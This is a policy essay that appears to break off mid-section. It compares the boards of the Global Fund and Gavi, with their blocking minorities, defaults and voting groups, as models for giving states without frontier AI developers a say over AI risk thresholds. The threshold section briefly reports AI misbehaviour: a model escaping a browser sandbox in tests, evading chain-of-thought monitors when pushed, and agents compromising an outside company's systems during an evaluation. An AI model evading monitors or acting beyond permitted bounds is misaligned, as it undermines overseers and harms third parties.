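# Constituency-based boards of global health funds as models for giving non-developing states a say over AI risk thresholds

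## What constituency boards are and who sets AI risk thresholds now

Companies in the United States and China develop almost all frontier AI models, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The United States holds about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers, and China holds about 15 per cent. These figures come from the first report of a United Nations scientific panel, as relayed by dpa-AFX in *UN Experts' First Global AI Study Warns Of Technology's 'too High' Risks*. A model that can break into well-defended computer systems can do so in any country, but most countries have had no part in deciding how capable such a model may become before its developer has to act.

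Global health funds offer one model for giving non-developing states a say over AI risk thresholds. The boards of the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria and of Gavi, the Vaccine Alliance, are divided into constituencies, which are groups of states or organisations that share one seat and choose who fills it. This lets a board of twenty or thirty people represent a very large number of states and still be small enough to take votes. It is less clear whether a country that shares its seat with a dozen others has any influence over those votes.

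Non-developing states might want such seats for decisions about AI. Here the term means states that host no frontier AI developer, whatever their income, so it includes both Norway and Sierra Leone.

### What a threshold does

An AI risk threshold is a stated level of capability or risk at which an AI developer must add safeguards, restrict release or stop. OpenAI crossed one of its own thresholds in September 2026. Its Preparedness Framework, the company's rulebook for dangerous capabilities, has a "Critical" level for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches this level if, without human intervention, it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, critical real-world systems and build working exploits for them. A model also reaches it if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a high-level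 goal.

OpenAI concluded that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was its first to meet the threshold. Astra had scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into exploits. OpenAI worried that the test material had leaked into the model's training, so it built a second test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, a browser component. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led sessions, it also escaped the protective sandbox of a hardened browser and ran commands on the computer running it.

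The designation affected Astra's development and release. OpenAI had already delayed parts of both while it strengthened its protections, and at first it limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. It released the model on 3 September, two days after announcing the designation. OpenAI had written the threshold, organised the tests, read the results, chosen the safeguards and decided that they were good enough for release.

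OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released with its model Astra, reports that Astra controls its chain of thought (the written reasoning that OpenAI monitors) better than its predecessor did, and that it could sometimes evade the monitors when testers pushed it to. OpenAI weighed this against other tests in which Astra broke security restrictions less often, and released the model. That may well have been the right decision, but one company made it about a risk that other people would share, and somebody else might have decided differently.

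A threshold can also be wrong in either direction. If it is too high, a dangerous model may be released or do damage before release, as when OpenAI's agents compromised the systems of an outside company, Hugging Face, during a cyber evaluation. If it is too low, countries that cannot build such models lose access to them, including for defensive uses. Banks and ministries outside the group of Astra testers, for example, did not have Astra's advanced cyber functions at launch. So there is no reason to expect every non-developing state to want strict thresholds.

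### Who sets thresholds at the end of 2026

AI companies mostly set the thresholds themselves. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have frameworks similar to OpenAI's. Under the Frontier Safety Commitments, made at the 2024 AI Seoul Summit, each company defines its own thresholds with input from "trusted actors", including its home government where appropriate. By definition, non-developing states are not home to any frontier developer, so they cannot give input as a home government.

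The European Union has gone furthest in taking part of the decision away from companies. Its Artificial Intelligence Act (2024) presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and so carries "systemic risk", once its training has used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against intruders. From August 2026, the European Commission can fine developers that fail in these duties. The Commission can also change the threshold, unless the European Parliament or the member states in the Council object. Most of the 27 member states host no frontier developer, so some non-developing states already have a say over a binding threshold. They have it because they belong to a large market where developers want to sell, and Sierra Leone cannot copy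 that. The threshold is also crude, because it measures computation rather than what a model can do. To decide how much risk is acceptable, companies that sign the Union's code of practice for these models (2025) again define their own tiers.

In the United States the national arrangement is voluntary. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House's Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities in September 2026, a four-point plan centred on independent audits and internal controls, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, saw it as a path towards self-regulation, and in many ways a good one, though with questions still open. Officials and companies set deadlines in early December,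 Reuters reported in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December. They also agreed to have minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance by then. These deadlines all concern who checks and by what procedure, and none sets a capability level at which a developer must stop.

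A broader set of governments signed a declaration in Paris on 9 November. The text that Government.nl published as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine of them: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Nine companies signed as well, among them Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. (BetaKit, in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, counted six governments and ten companies. The declaration is open to new signatures, which may explain the extra governments but not the missing company.)

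Several of the nine governments are non-developing, so some non-developing states have at least signed a text on frontier AI alongside OpenAI. The signatories promised a common framework for evaluating models and managing their risks, with a shared public repository that could hold testing methods and results. The declaration contains no threshold. Developers must comply with safety standards that "competent national authorities" establish or recognise, but an authority with no developer in its territory has much less leverage over them. BetaKit noted that the American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta had not signed, and that enforcement was unclear.

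Britain wants something firmer. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that he hoped for a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety at the G20 summit of November 2027, as IBTimes UK reported in *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. His four proposed safeguards are human control, transparency about risks and incidents, independent assessment, and public benefit. They do not include a capability level. Britain's AI Security Institute is due to offer draft international technical standards for discussion, but it says in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it does not want to mandate requirements. The G20's only members are 19 countries, the European Union and the African Union, so most African states would have to rely on the African Union's seat.

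### Where non-developing states sit now

Non-developing states have a more regular place at the United Nations, in two bodies that the General Assembly created in August 2025. According to the United Nations, the idea for the first, a scientific panel, came from the Global Digital Compact, which governments adopted in 2024.

The UN General Assembly's founding resolution for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), sets the rules for appointing its 40 members. The Secretary-General holds an open call and recommends 40 people on the basis of expertise and of geographical and gender balance, and the Assembly appoints them for three years. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, UN employees may not serve, and candidates must disclose their financial, professional and personal conflicts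 of interest. The Panel differs fundamentally from a constituency board because its members serve in a personal capacity. A Ugandan member, for example, does not represent Uganda or a group of African states.

More than 2,600 people were candidates for the first Panel, and two UN agencies and the UN's digital office reviewed them, according to Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*. IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* records that his nominees included people from Latvia, Nigeria, Pakistan, Saint Kitts and Nevis, Senegal and Uganda, along with two from the United States. The United States, which has most of the world's AI computing power, objected to the Panel itself, calling it and its companion body a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. It asked for a recorded vote on who should write the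 Panel's report and lost by 117 to 2. Only Paraguay voted with it, while Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*.

That report is an annual summary of existing research, which the resolution requires to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The first edition, a preliminary one, appeared on 1 July 2026. It warns that safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities. It also finds that governments need evidence to act well, but that by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late (the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page gives this as a crucial finding). Anyone who sets thresholds will face this problem, and the Panel's mandate does not let it require developers to do anything about it.

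The second body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, meets once a year for up to two days. Every government has an equal seat, and developing countries take part with full standing and "not as observers", as the UN put it in a statement quoted in IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026). Delegations from 163 countries and more than 60 ministers attended the first meeting, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The resolution describes a platform for discussing cooperation and sharing lessons. The two co-chairs write a summary at the end, and the resolution provides for no vote on thresholds or anything else.

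In Geneva, UN Secretary-General António Guterres named red lines as one of four priorities, alongside safety, capacity and transparency, IISD reported. A red line on an AI capability would in effect be a threshold. Governments seem to have ranked other things higher. In the more than 1,500 written submissions sent before the meeting, they were the only kind of participant to put capacity-building first, according to IT-Online, while most others put safety first. This result covers all governments together, so it cannot show what non-developing states in particular want. It does suggest that many of them might use any influence they gained to seek access and training before thresholds.

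Both UN bodies have one chair from a developed country and one from a developing country, a division that doesn't suit AI risk thresholds because it doesn't match which countries host frontier developers. Estonia, which hosts none, held the developed country's chair at the first Dialogue. China hosts several but aligns itself with developing countries in the Group of 77 and China. Speaking for that group at the vote on the Panel, Uruguay asked for the "fair inclusion" of developing countries in AI governance. A threshold panel that used the UN's categories could group China with Uganda and the United States with Estonia.

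The mandates of both bodies could still grow, because the Assembly may reconsider their terms during a review of the Global Digital Compact in September 2027. The second Dialogue will meet in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, co-chaired by Saint Kitts and Nevis and the Republic of Korea. The co-chairs must also lead talks among governments to reach "common understandings" on priorities, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). These understandings will feed into the September review. Under the current resolution, neither body can set a threshold, and both must keep to non-military AI.

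### Two funds that did not give each state a vote

The health funds instead have boards with far fewer seats and the power to make decisions. Gavi, founded in 2000, helps lower-income countries buy and deliver vaccines. The Global Fund, founded in 2002, pays for programmes against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria. Each takes in money from donors, mainly governments and private foundations, and supports implementing countries, which receive the money or vaccines and run the programmes. The Global Fund's board splits its 20 votes equally between donors and implementers, and has eight non-voting members, including the World Health Organization and the World Bank. Gavi's board has 18 seats for institutions and constituencies, nine for unaffiliated members, who sit as individuals, and one for its chief executive.

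The two funds do not give each state one vote, partly because states were not their only founders. Gómez and Atun (2013), in *Emergence of multilateral proto-institutions in global health and new approaches to governance*, contrast the funds with the World Bank and the Asian Development Bank, which states created alone. Coalitions of governments, campaigners and other non-state groups created the funds, and a rule of one state, one vote would have left the non-state founders without a vote. Money is probably the other reason, though this is an inference from how the funds work. Implementing countries far outnumber donor governments, and a donor that can withhold its contribution has little reason to let an assembly of recipients spend it. Votes in proportion to contributions, roughly the World Bank's method, would have left the poorest countries with almost no votes. Gómez and Atun argue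 that the funds' mixed origins made them more open and responsive than the banks. They chose their four cases expecting to find this difference, which makes the comparison a weaker test. They also concede that a seat makes a group more likely to be heard but does not guarantee a responsive board.

### Three tests of influence

States need votes to turn a hearing into influence, and how much influence those votes give them depends on the blocking minority and the default. The blocking minority is the smallest number of votes that can stop a motion. If a board has *n* votes and a motion needs *q* of them, the blocking minority is *n* − *q* + 1, so on a board of 15 where a motion needs 10, any six members can stop it. The default is what holds if the board fails to agree.

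The value of a blocking vote depends on which rule applies when a panel fails to agree. Suppose six non-developing states on a panel of 15 block an AI risk threshold they think is too weak. If each company's own threshold then applies by default, the six have replaced a weak public rule with private ones that may be weaker. If the default is instead that no developer may release a model above a certain level until the panel agrees, the block will bring the other nine members back to negotiate.

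The first test of weaker states' influence on a board is therefore whether they can block a decision. That depends not only on how many seats they hold but also on what happens if the board makes no decision and on how united they are, since a constituency of many countries has a single delegate who may have to vote against the wishes of some of them.

The second test is whether they can start a decision by putting a proposal before the board and getting it passed. States that can only block proposals can protect what they have but cannot obtain anything new. Starting a decision also takes staff to write the proposal and information to base it on. For an AI threshold, that information would be test results like those OpenAI had on Astra, most of which originate inside the developer.

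The third is whether non-developing states can change the rules, including the number of seats, who shares them and how many votes a motion needs. At the United Nations they can, because a majority of the General Assembly can rewrite the terms of the Panel and the Dialogue in 2027 even if the United States objects. On a board that controls money or the release of a model, members who would lose from a new rule can usually vote on it.

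## The Global Fund board and its two voting groups

Developing-country governments hold seven of the 20 votes on the Global Fund's board, yet the way the board counts votes lets them stop a motion that every donor supports. The Bylaws, which the board last amended in May 2022, set out both the seats and the counting rule (Global Fund, 2022).

### Who holds the seats

Developing countries, in the economic sense, hold seven of the voting seats, one for each of the World Health Organization's six regions and a second for Africa. Public donors hold eight. The other five belong to developing-country NGOs, developed-country NGOs, communities affected by the three diseases, private foundations and the private sector.

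The seats form two voting groups of ten. The donor group combines the eight public donor seats with the foundation and private-sector seats. The implementer group combines the seven developing-country seats with the communities seat and the two NGO seats, one of which represents NGOs from developed countries.

The table shows who employed each board member in November 2026, according to the Global Fund's *Members* page.

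| Donor group seat | Board member's employer | Implementer group seat | Board member's employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, Switzerland and Australia | Canadian government | Eastern and Southern Africa | South African government |
| European Commission, Belgium, Italy, Portugal and Spain | European Commission | West and Central Africa | Nigerian government |
| France | French government | South East Asia | Maldivian government |
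| Germany | German government | Eastern Mediterranean | Tunisian university hospital |
| Japan and Republic of Korea | Japanese government | Eastern Europe and Central Asia | Management Sciences for Health |
| Point Seven (Sweden, with Denmark as alternate) | Swedish government | Latin America and Caribbean | None (independent consultant) |
| United Kingdom | British government | Western Pacific | Wan Smolbag Theatre |
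| United States | US government | Developing-country NGOs | Malaysian AIDS Council |
| Private foundations | Gates Foundation | Developed-country NGOs | Elizabeth Glaser Pediatric AIDS Foundation |
| Private sector | Goodbye Malaria | Communities | Global Action for Trans Equality |

Serving officials hold all eight public donor seats but only three of the seven developing-country seats: South Africa's deputy health minister, Nigeria's health minister and the top civil servant in the Maldives' health ministry. The other four developing-country members are a hospital department head, a consultant and two managers of health programmes or partnerships. A consultant may know the Fund better than a new minister. Latin America's board member, for instance, had already been its alternate and sits on a board committee. But a consultant probably has less authority than a minister to commit a region's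 governments to a position.

Board members normally serve for two years, and each constituency decides how to run its seat. The EECA Constituency, whose members share the seat for Eastern Europe and Central Asia, admits new members only with its leadership group's approval and corresponds in English. Board members must act in the Fund's best interests, but the Bylaws make this duty "subject to their respective representative roles", which seems to put the constituency first.

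The board also has eight non-voting members: the chair, the vice-chair, the Executive Director, and representatives of the World Health Organization, UNAIDS (the UN's AIDS programme), the World Bank, a constituency of partner organisations, and additional public donors. These donors have each pledged at least $10 million in the current replenishment, the periodic round in which donors pledge money, but belong to no voting constituency. Qatar currently fills their seat.

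### How a motion passes

Under Article 7.6 of the Global Fund's Bylaws, the board must first try to reach consensus. If all practical efforts fail, any voting member may call for a vote. The motion then needs a double majority, with support from two thirds of the members present in the donor group and two thirds of those present in the implementer group.

When all 20 members attend, a motion needs seven votes from each group of ten (two thirds, rounded up), so four members of either group can block it. A motion can pass with 14 votes if seven come from each group, but it fails with 16 if ten come from one group and six from the other.

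Any four of the seven developing-country members can block a motion on their own. The two members for sub-Saharan Africa need two allies to do so. The two NGO members and the communities member together have three votes, so they need one developing-country member to join them.

No single donor can block a motion either, including the United States. Unnamed sources cited by Djoko Kamgain (2026) in *Global Fund Board's 54th Meeting* said that it withheld its support from a spending decision the board approved in February 2026. But France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States each have their own seat, so together they can block any motion. The two sub-Saharan seats represent 46 countries, according to the African Constituency's *Africa's voice at the 55th Global Fund Board Meeting*, but those countries cannot block a motion by themselves because they share only two votes.

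Implementers also have much less power to pass a proposal than to block one. Even if all ten vote for a proposal, it needs seven of the ten donor-group votes to pass.

The rule requires two thirds of the members present, so absences can change how many votes are needed to pass or block a motion. If only six, seven or eight members of a group attend, three of them can block. The NGO and communities members could then stop a motion by themselves. The quorum is six members from each group, and with that attendance a motion could pass with eight votes, four from each group. Attendance this low is probably rare, since each member can send an alternate. Abstaining has the same effect as voting no, because a member who abstains is still present.

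In early 2004 each group had nine votes and the communities seat had none, as Bernard Rivers reported in *Board Decisions Regarding Governance*. Rivers founded Aidspan, an NGO in Nairobi that monitors the Fund. Members who wanted to give the communities a vote discussed adding one vote to each group to keep the balance. Each group now has ten votes, and the communities seat has one of them.

They also discussed a board of three groups with seven votes each: donor governments, recipient governments, and a civil-society group that would include foundations and companies. A motion would have needed four votes from each group. Four recipient governments could still have blocked a motion, as they can now, but three of them and one NGO could not. The civil-society group would have gained its own veto.

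### When the board cannot leave a decision open

The board does not use the double majority to narrow the field for Executive Director, who runs the Fund from day to day. According to a paper for its February board meeting (Global Fund, 2026), members rank the four or five finalists in rounds, giving five points to their first choice, three to their second and one to their third. The candidate with the fewest points drops out of each round until one remains. The board then holds a yes-or-no vote on that candidate under the usual double majority.

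If that vote fails, the board lowers the threshold in steps. The candidate first needs 14 of the 20 votes, including more than half of each group. If that fails too, any 14 votes are enough, and at the final step any 11 are enough. All ten members of either the donor or the implementer group could then appoint the Executive Director with one vote from the other group, even if its other nine members objected.

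The group veto is therefore weaker on the choice of Executive Director, a post the Fund could not easily leave vacant. Implementers who block a candidate at the first vote know that the donor group may need only one of their votes later. The board approved these steps in October 2017, before it voted on any candidate, so that members would judge the procedure on its merits. The procedure was still in force for the 2026 selection, and the Global Fund announced Mark Dybul's appointment on 28 October.

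### When silence counts as consent

The board can also act under a no-objection procedure, in which a motion passes unless a set number of members object. Four objections from one voting group stop an ordinary motion, the same number needed to block it at a fully attended meeting. However, a member who stays silent under this procedure helps the motion pass, whereas a member who stays silent at a meeting does not help it reach the required two thirds.

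A different rule applies to a motion not to fund something, which stands unless four members of each group object. If all ten implementers and three donor-group members objected to a motion to refuse a grant, the refusal would stand even though 13 of the 20 members opposed it. A motion to approve the same grant would fail if only four donor-group members objected.

The money therefore stays unspent by default. The Bylaws do not explain the difference, which may be meant to stop one group from saving grants that the Fund's reviewers have advised against. It also removes the implementers' veto over a kind of decision that matters greatly to them. Four implementers could block the same refusal in an ordinary board vote with everyone present.

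Aidspan's *Casting a Vote Against (Some) Electronic Voting* describes two refusals that passed in this way. The Fund's staff had recommended against a second phase of funding for a tuberculosis grant in Sri Lanka and an HIV grant in Zanzibar. Every delegation received an email, and only those that objected had to reply. Some objected, but too few to block either refusal. Aidspan argued that the procedure suits routine business but works badly for controversial decisions and for those that could seriously harm a country. Opposition from some delegations was not enough to make the board debate either refusal in person, though two cases cannot show how often the procedure changes a result.

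A panel on AI risk thresholds could use the same rule, letting a motion stand unless both groups object. If the rule covered motions to forbid a model's release, the states that host developers could not overturn one by themselves. If it covered motions to allow a release, non-developing states could not block one by themselves.

### One country's share of a vote

The United States has one of the board's 20 votes, or 5 per cent. In 2016 Burundi shared a seat with 19 other countries, which gave it 0.25 per cent of the votes, and Nigeria shared one with 21 others, which gave it 0.23 per cent. The calculation comes from *Global constitutionalism, applied to global health governance* (Ooms and Hammonds, 2016), a paper on whether global health bodies meet basic constitutional standards.

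The sub-Saharan constituencies have since grown from a combined 42 countries to 46. Each country now has 0.23 per cent of the board's votes in the constituency of 22 and 0.21 per cent in the constituency of 24, while the United States has 22 to 24 times as much.

Ooms and Hammonds tested the Global Fund board against sovereign equality, the principle behind the UN's rule of one vote for each state. They judged it "not quite democratic" by that standard, because about 20 high-income countries had as many votes as about 170 low- and middle-income ones.

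The Global Fund board looked more equal when Ooms and Hammonds compared people instead of states. An average Belgian had about four times the voting share of an average Nigerian. At the World Bank, where votes depend on shareholdings, the ratio was about 40 to one. At the World Health Organization, where each state has one vote, an average Belgian had about 30 times the voting share of an average American. Ooms and Hammonds say that this comparison has little political meaning.

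The group veto partly answers the criticism, because the board counts donor and implementer votes separately. Four implementers could block a motion even if donors held 50 seats instead of ten. Dividing 5 per cent by 22 ignores this and treats all the votes as a single pool, in which ten donor votes could outweigh six or seven from implementers. The American seat also carries no more weight than the Nigerian delegate's, since each needs three allies from its own group to block a motion.

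Voting in two groups protects implementers as a group more than it protects any one country. Burundi, for example, has no vote of its own. It can only try to persuade the board member for Eastern and Southern Africa, currently a South African deputy minister, and if he votes yes, the board does not count Burundi's objection. In a later dispute, African governments asked for another seat, which would reduce the number of countries sharing each seat but would not give each country a vote.

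Ooms and Hammonds have a second objection, which the veto does not address. They imagine that the board wants to turn the Fund into a general fund for health, and that opposition comes from only four donor seats: the United States, France, Germany, and one that Australia and the United Kingdom then shared. They write that the others would still have a majority in both voting groups. They would have a simple majority, but Article 7.6 requires two thirds, so the four could block the change by leaving it with only six of the donor group's ten votes.

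Their larger point is that the four would not need to, because the other members would give up if two or three of the four warned that they would stop contributing. This seems plausible, since donors choose whether and how much to give. A donor that loses a vote can still reduce its next pledge, while an implementer has no similar threat.

### What happens before a vote

The board first tries to reach consensus, so much of the bargaining happens before it meets. According to a guide to the board by the Global Fund Advocates Network, a civil-society coalition, the board's committees usually meet six to eight weeks ahead (GFAN 2025). Delegations then receive 20 to 30 documents and presentations, consult their constituencies, and circulate short statements of their positions so that others can see where they disagree. The communities and NGO delegations meet to agree on what they want, then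 lobby donors, governments, foundations and companies. Some of these talks settle a dispute or produce an agreed amendment before the board meets.

Board members also confer in private. Before the July 2026 meeting, they and their alternates spent a day and a half at a retreat looking for points of agreement and disagreement, according to the Developing Country NGO Delegation's *Key Outcomes from the 55 Global Fund Board Meeting* (2026). In May 2025 the board moved a discussion of changes to existing grants to the end of its agenda so that members could first discuss the changes in closed sessions, GFAN reported.

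A blocking minority can be useful in these talks even if nobody calls a vote. *Options for Reforming the Global Fund Board* (Rivers, 2014) reports that delegations sometimes threatened to organise such a minority, in committees and in the full board. The paper draws on interviews with more than two dozen insiders and experts and on a decade of attending board meetings.

However, a delegation needs to have read the documents and found its allies to make a credible threat. Rivers reported that members from developing-country governments were more likely than others to arrive poorly prepared, because most had few support staff. The finance committee's work was so complicated that many delegations never offered a candidate, and in March 2014 the board had to ask again for qualified people. These observations are twelve years old, and some constituencies may be better staffed now.

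The board now has three standing committees: Strategy, Audit and Finance, and Ethics and Governance. Aidspan reported that in 2019 the board chose to select committee members according to agreed principles instead of a fixed rotation. This makes it easier to choose people with the right skills, but a constituency cannot rely on rotation to get a committee seat.

The Bylaws require the two groups to alternate in only two posts, chair and vice-chair, which they swap every three years. Erna Solberg, a former prime minister of Norway, became chair in October 2026, with Javier Hourcade Bellocq as vice-chair, both for three-year terms (Global Fund, 2026). Hourcade Bellocq previously held the communities seat in the implementer group, so the donor group should now hold the chair until 2029.

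The chair and vice-chair do not vote, but together they can act for the board on urgent matters between meetings. If they disagree, the chair decides, so the group whose turn it is to hold the chair has an advantage in an emergency.

Alternation does not guarantee that a government from the group gets the post. In 2004 the recipients' group was due to supply the vice-chair, and according to Rivers, some government members felt it was India's "turn". India's health minister withdrew just before the vote. The board then elected Hélène Rossert, who ran a French AIDS organisation and represented developed-country NGOs, which sat in the recipients' group.

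Critics also claim that small groups of powerful states use formal and informal channels to gain an advantage in the board's decisions. *A concept in flux* (Bruen, Brugha and colleagues, 2014) reports this claim from earlier research and adds that the quality of the board's deliberation is hard to assess, so the evidence about what happens in private is weak.

Bruen and colleagues give firmer examples of financial pressure. The US Congress authorised withholding a quarter of the American contribution until the Fund took steps that included creating an independent inspector's office. In July 2005 the board agreed to create one. The United States also refused to pay for generic HIV medicines until its own drug regulator had cleared them, and some board members complained that this weakened the board's deliberations. The United States did not need the blocking minority in either case. Bruen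 and colleagues also found that donors had clashed over which health programmes to favour, so the donor group does not always act together.

### Proposals to change the rule

One of Rivers's 20 recommendations in 2014 was to abolish the double majority and let a motion pass with two thirds of the whole board, wherever the votes came from. He argued that the double majority had been necessary to make everyone accept that rich governments must not push through whatever they wanted, but that by 2014 everyone did. None of the six comparable organisations he examined had such a restrictive rule.

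At full attendance, his proposal would still require 14 votes to pass a motion, but blocking one would take seven members instead of four. The ten donor-group members could pass a motion with the support of four implementers and overrule the other six. The seven developing-country members could still block a motion, but only if all seven voted against it or other members joined them.

The argument for the change looks weaker than it did in 2014. An editorial in Aidspan's *54th Global Fund Board meeting* (2026) listed U.S. influence among the pressures on the Fund and warned that its choices might shift risk onto African countries. Even if every donor accepts in principle that it should not dominate, implementers have good reason to want a rule that still works if one changes its mind.

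Rivers also asked the board to consider keeping the seats but dropping the two groups, because Russia, China and India were beginning to give money as well as receive it. Ooms and Hammonds noted two years later that Brazil and China were still in the recipients' group, although it included countries that no longer applied for money or no longer qualified for it. An AI panel with two groups would have a similar problem when a non-developing state gained a frontier developer. It would need a rule for moving that state to the other group, and the move could change who could block a decision.

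Rivers made two further proposals that would have brought in people without a constituency. The first was to add two independent board members, who would vote only if the double majority were abolished. The second was to create an executive committee that could make decisions the board delegated to it. It would have nine voting members: two from the donor side, two from the implementer side, the two independents and the three committee chairs. Passing a motion would take six votes, so the two implementers would need two allies to block one. The whole board would elect all four donor and implementer members, so donors would have a say in which implementers sat on the committee. The committee would probably work faster than the board, where, according to Rivers, there could be 150 people in the room and members could wait half an hour to speak, but implementers would have no veto over its decisions.

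The board has since made several changes that resemble his less contentious ideas. It created the committee for ethics and governance as part of the reform described in the Global Fund's *Enhanced Governance Structure* paper. In 2018 it set up a committee to find candidates for chair and vice-chair, and the Global Fund's *Terms of Reference for the Board Leadership Nomination Committee* (2018) sets out that committee's duties. It has also lengthened the terms of the chair and vice-chair from two years to three. But the 2022 Bylaws keep the two groups and the double majority, and they don't provide for independent board members or an executive committee.

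The amendment rule in Article 18 helps to explain why. It lets the board amend the Bylaws at any time and sets no special majority, so the double majority presumably still applies. Four implementers could therefore block the abolition of their veto, and four donor-group members could block any change that gave implementers more power.

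## The Gavi board and its single vote

Implementing governments have no veto on Gavi's board, because Gavi counts all the votes in one pool. Their five board members need five allies to block a motion, whereas at the Global Fund any four developing-country members can block one by themselves.

### Who votes

Gavi's board has 28 members, all of whom can vote except the chief executive. The other 27 are 18 representatives and nine unaffiliated members (Gavi, 2026).

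Implementing governments and donor governments each hold five of the 18 representative seats. The World Health Organization, UNICEF (the UN children's agency), the World Bank and the Gates Foundation have one each. Vaccine manufacturers have two, one for companies from industrialised countries and one for companies from developing countries. Civil society has one seat, and the group of technical health and research institutes has one. The World Health Organization and the World Bank can therefore vote at Gavi, though not at the Global Fund.

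Under Gavi's *Board and Board Committee Operating Procedures* (2020), the implementing countries form five clusters with one seat each, and the donors arrange their five seats around large "anchor" donors. If the countries in a cluster disagree about who should hold their seat, they must first try to settle it themselves. If they fail, the Governance Committee makes a recommendation to the board.

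A constituency normally gets the member it chooses. The Governance Committee can reject a candidate who lacks the minimum qualifications or whom the constituency chose in breach of its own process. If the constituency appeals, the rejection stands only with the board's approval. The board can remove a sitting member for fraud or a similar reason by a three-quarters vote, but the constituency then picks the successor.

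The board chooses its chair from among its voting members. Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand, became chair in January 2026 after a unanimous decision, according to the press release *Helen Clark Named As New Chair of the Gavi Board* on allAfrica. She presumably holds one of the unaffiliated seats. Unlike the Global Fund's Bylaws, Gavi's Statutes do not require the post to alternate between donors and implementers.

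### Why ten votes matter

Under Article 15 of the Statutes, in the version that Gavi (2018) adopted, the board must make all reasonable efforts to reach consensus. If it fails, a motion needs the support of two thirds of the members "present and voting", in the English wording of Gavi's *Review of Statutes and By-Laws* (2017). A majority of the voting members must attend.

The two-thirds rule is very probably still in force, although the board revised the Statutes again in June 2020. The main changes in Gavi's *Revision of Statutes and Introduction of Operating Procedures* (2020) concern how the board appoints its members and organises itself, and do not include Article 15. The procedures the board adopted at the same meeting still rely on Article 15 for the quorum and for decisions.

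When all 27 members vote, a motion needs 18 votes to pass, so ten members can block it. The five implementing governments cannot do so alone. If the World Health Organization, UNICEF, civil society and the research institutes all joined them, they would have nine votes, one short of the ten needed. The five donor governments cannot block a motion alone either, and the Gates Foundation's vote would bring them only to six.

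Gavi does not count members who abstain, which makes a motion easier to pass. If all five implementing governments abstained and everyone else voted, the motion would need 15 votes instead of 18. At the Global Fund, an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. A health minister who dislikes a proposal but does not want to offend a donor can therefore help to block it by abstaining at the Global Fund, but would help to pass it by abstaining at Gavi.

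The table shows how the numbers change as fewer members vote, assuming that all five implementing governments do.

| Members voting | Votes needed to pass | Votes needed to block | Allies the five governments need |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 (everyone) | 18 | 10 | 5 |
| 25 | 17 | 9 | 4 |
| 22 | 15 | 8 | 3 |
| 14 (the quorum) | 10 | 5 | 0 |

The five can block a motion by themselves only if 14 or fewer members vote. That is unlikely at an ordinary meeting, since each representative can have an alternate.

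The board tries for consensus first, so it may seldom need to vote. A single objector can win changes to a proposal as long as the other members want to avoid a vote. But members also know how a vote would go if talks failed, so five objectors who would lose 22 to five have less bargaining power than four Global Fund members who would win.

Gavi does give each voting member a veto over decisions made in writing. Between meetings, the board can act by post or email only if every voting member approves, so a member who does not answer stops the motion. The board handles its accounts, its minutes and most appointments under a no-objection procedure, in which a single objection stops the motion. At the Global Fund, stopping an ordinary motion takes four objections from one group. Gavi approved its 2024 accounts under the no-objection procedure (Gavi 2025). The veto mostly lets a member delay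 a decision, however, because the chair can bring the matter to a meeting at ten business days' notice, or two in exceptional circumstances, and a two-thirds vote can then approve it.

The single pool makes it easier for implementing governments to initiate action. Any member may ask the board to take up a matter, and any four can call a meeting, so the five implementing governments can force a discussion without help. To win the vote they need 13 more members, none of whom has to be a donor. Even if the five donor governments, the Gates Foundation and both manufacturers voted against a proposal, the 19 remaining members could pass it with one vote to spare. At the Global Fund, implementing governments would need seven votes from the donor group.

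This advantage is probably smaller in practice, since donors who lost such a vote could cut their next pledge. The Gates Foundation alone had committed $4.1 billion by June 2022.

Implementing governments cannot protect their own seats either. Article 25 lets the board amend the Statutes by consensus or, failing that, by a two-thirds majority of all its members, not just those present. That takes at least 18 votes, so the other 22 voting members could cut the number of implementing seats over the objections of all five governments. Gavi must also submit any amendment to the Swiss authority that supervises foundations, but the authority's concern is whether the change complies with Swiss law. At the Global Fund, four implementers could probably stop such a cut.

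### Do the unaffiliated members help?

Nine of the 27 votes belong to people who answer to no constituency. Their seats probably go back to a time when Gavi had two boards, an arrangement that Klabbers (2025) describes in *The Private Sector and Gavi, the Vaccine Alliance*. A board with governments, agencies and companies on it set the direction of the programmes, and a board of private individuals decided how to spend the money. The two merged when Gavi became a Swiss foundation in 2009.

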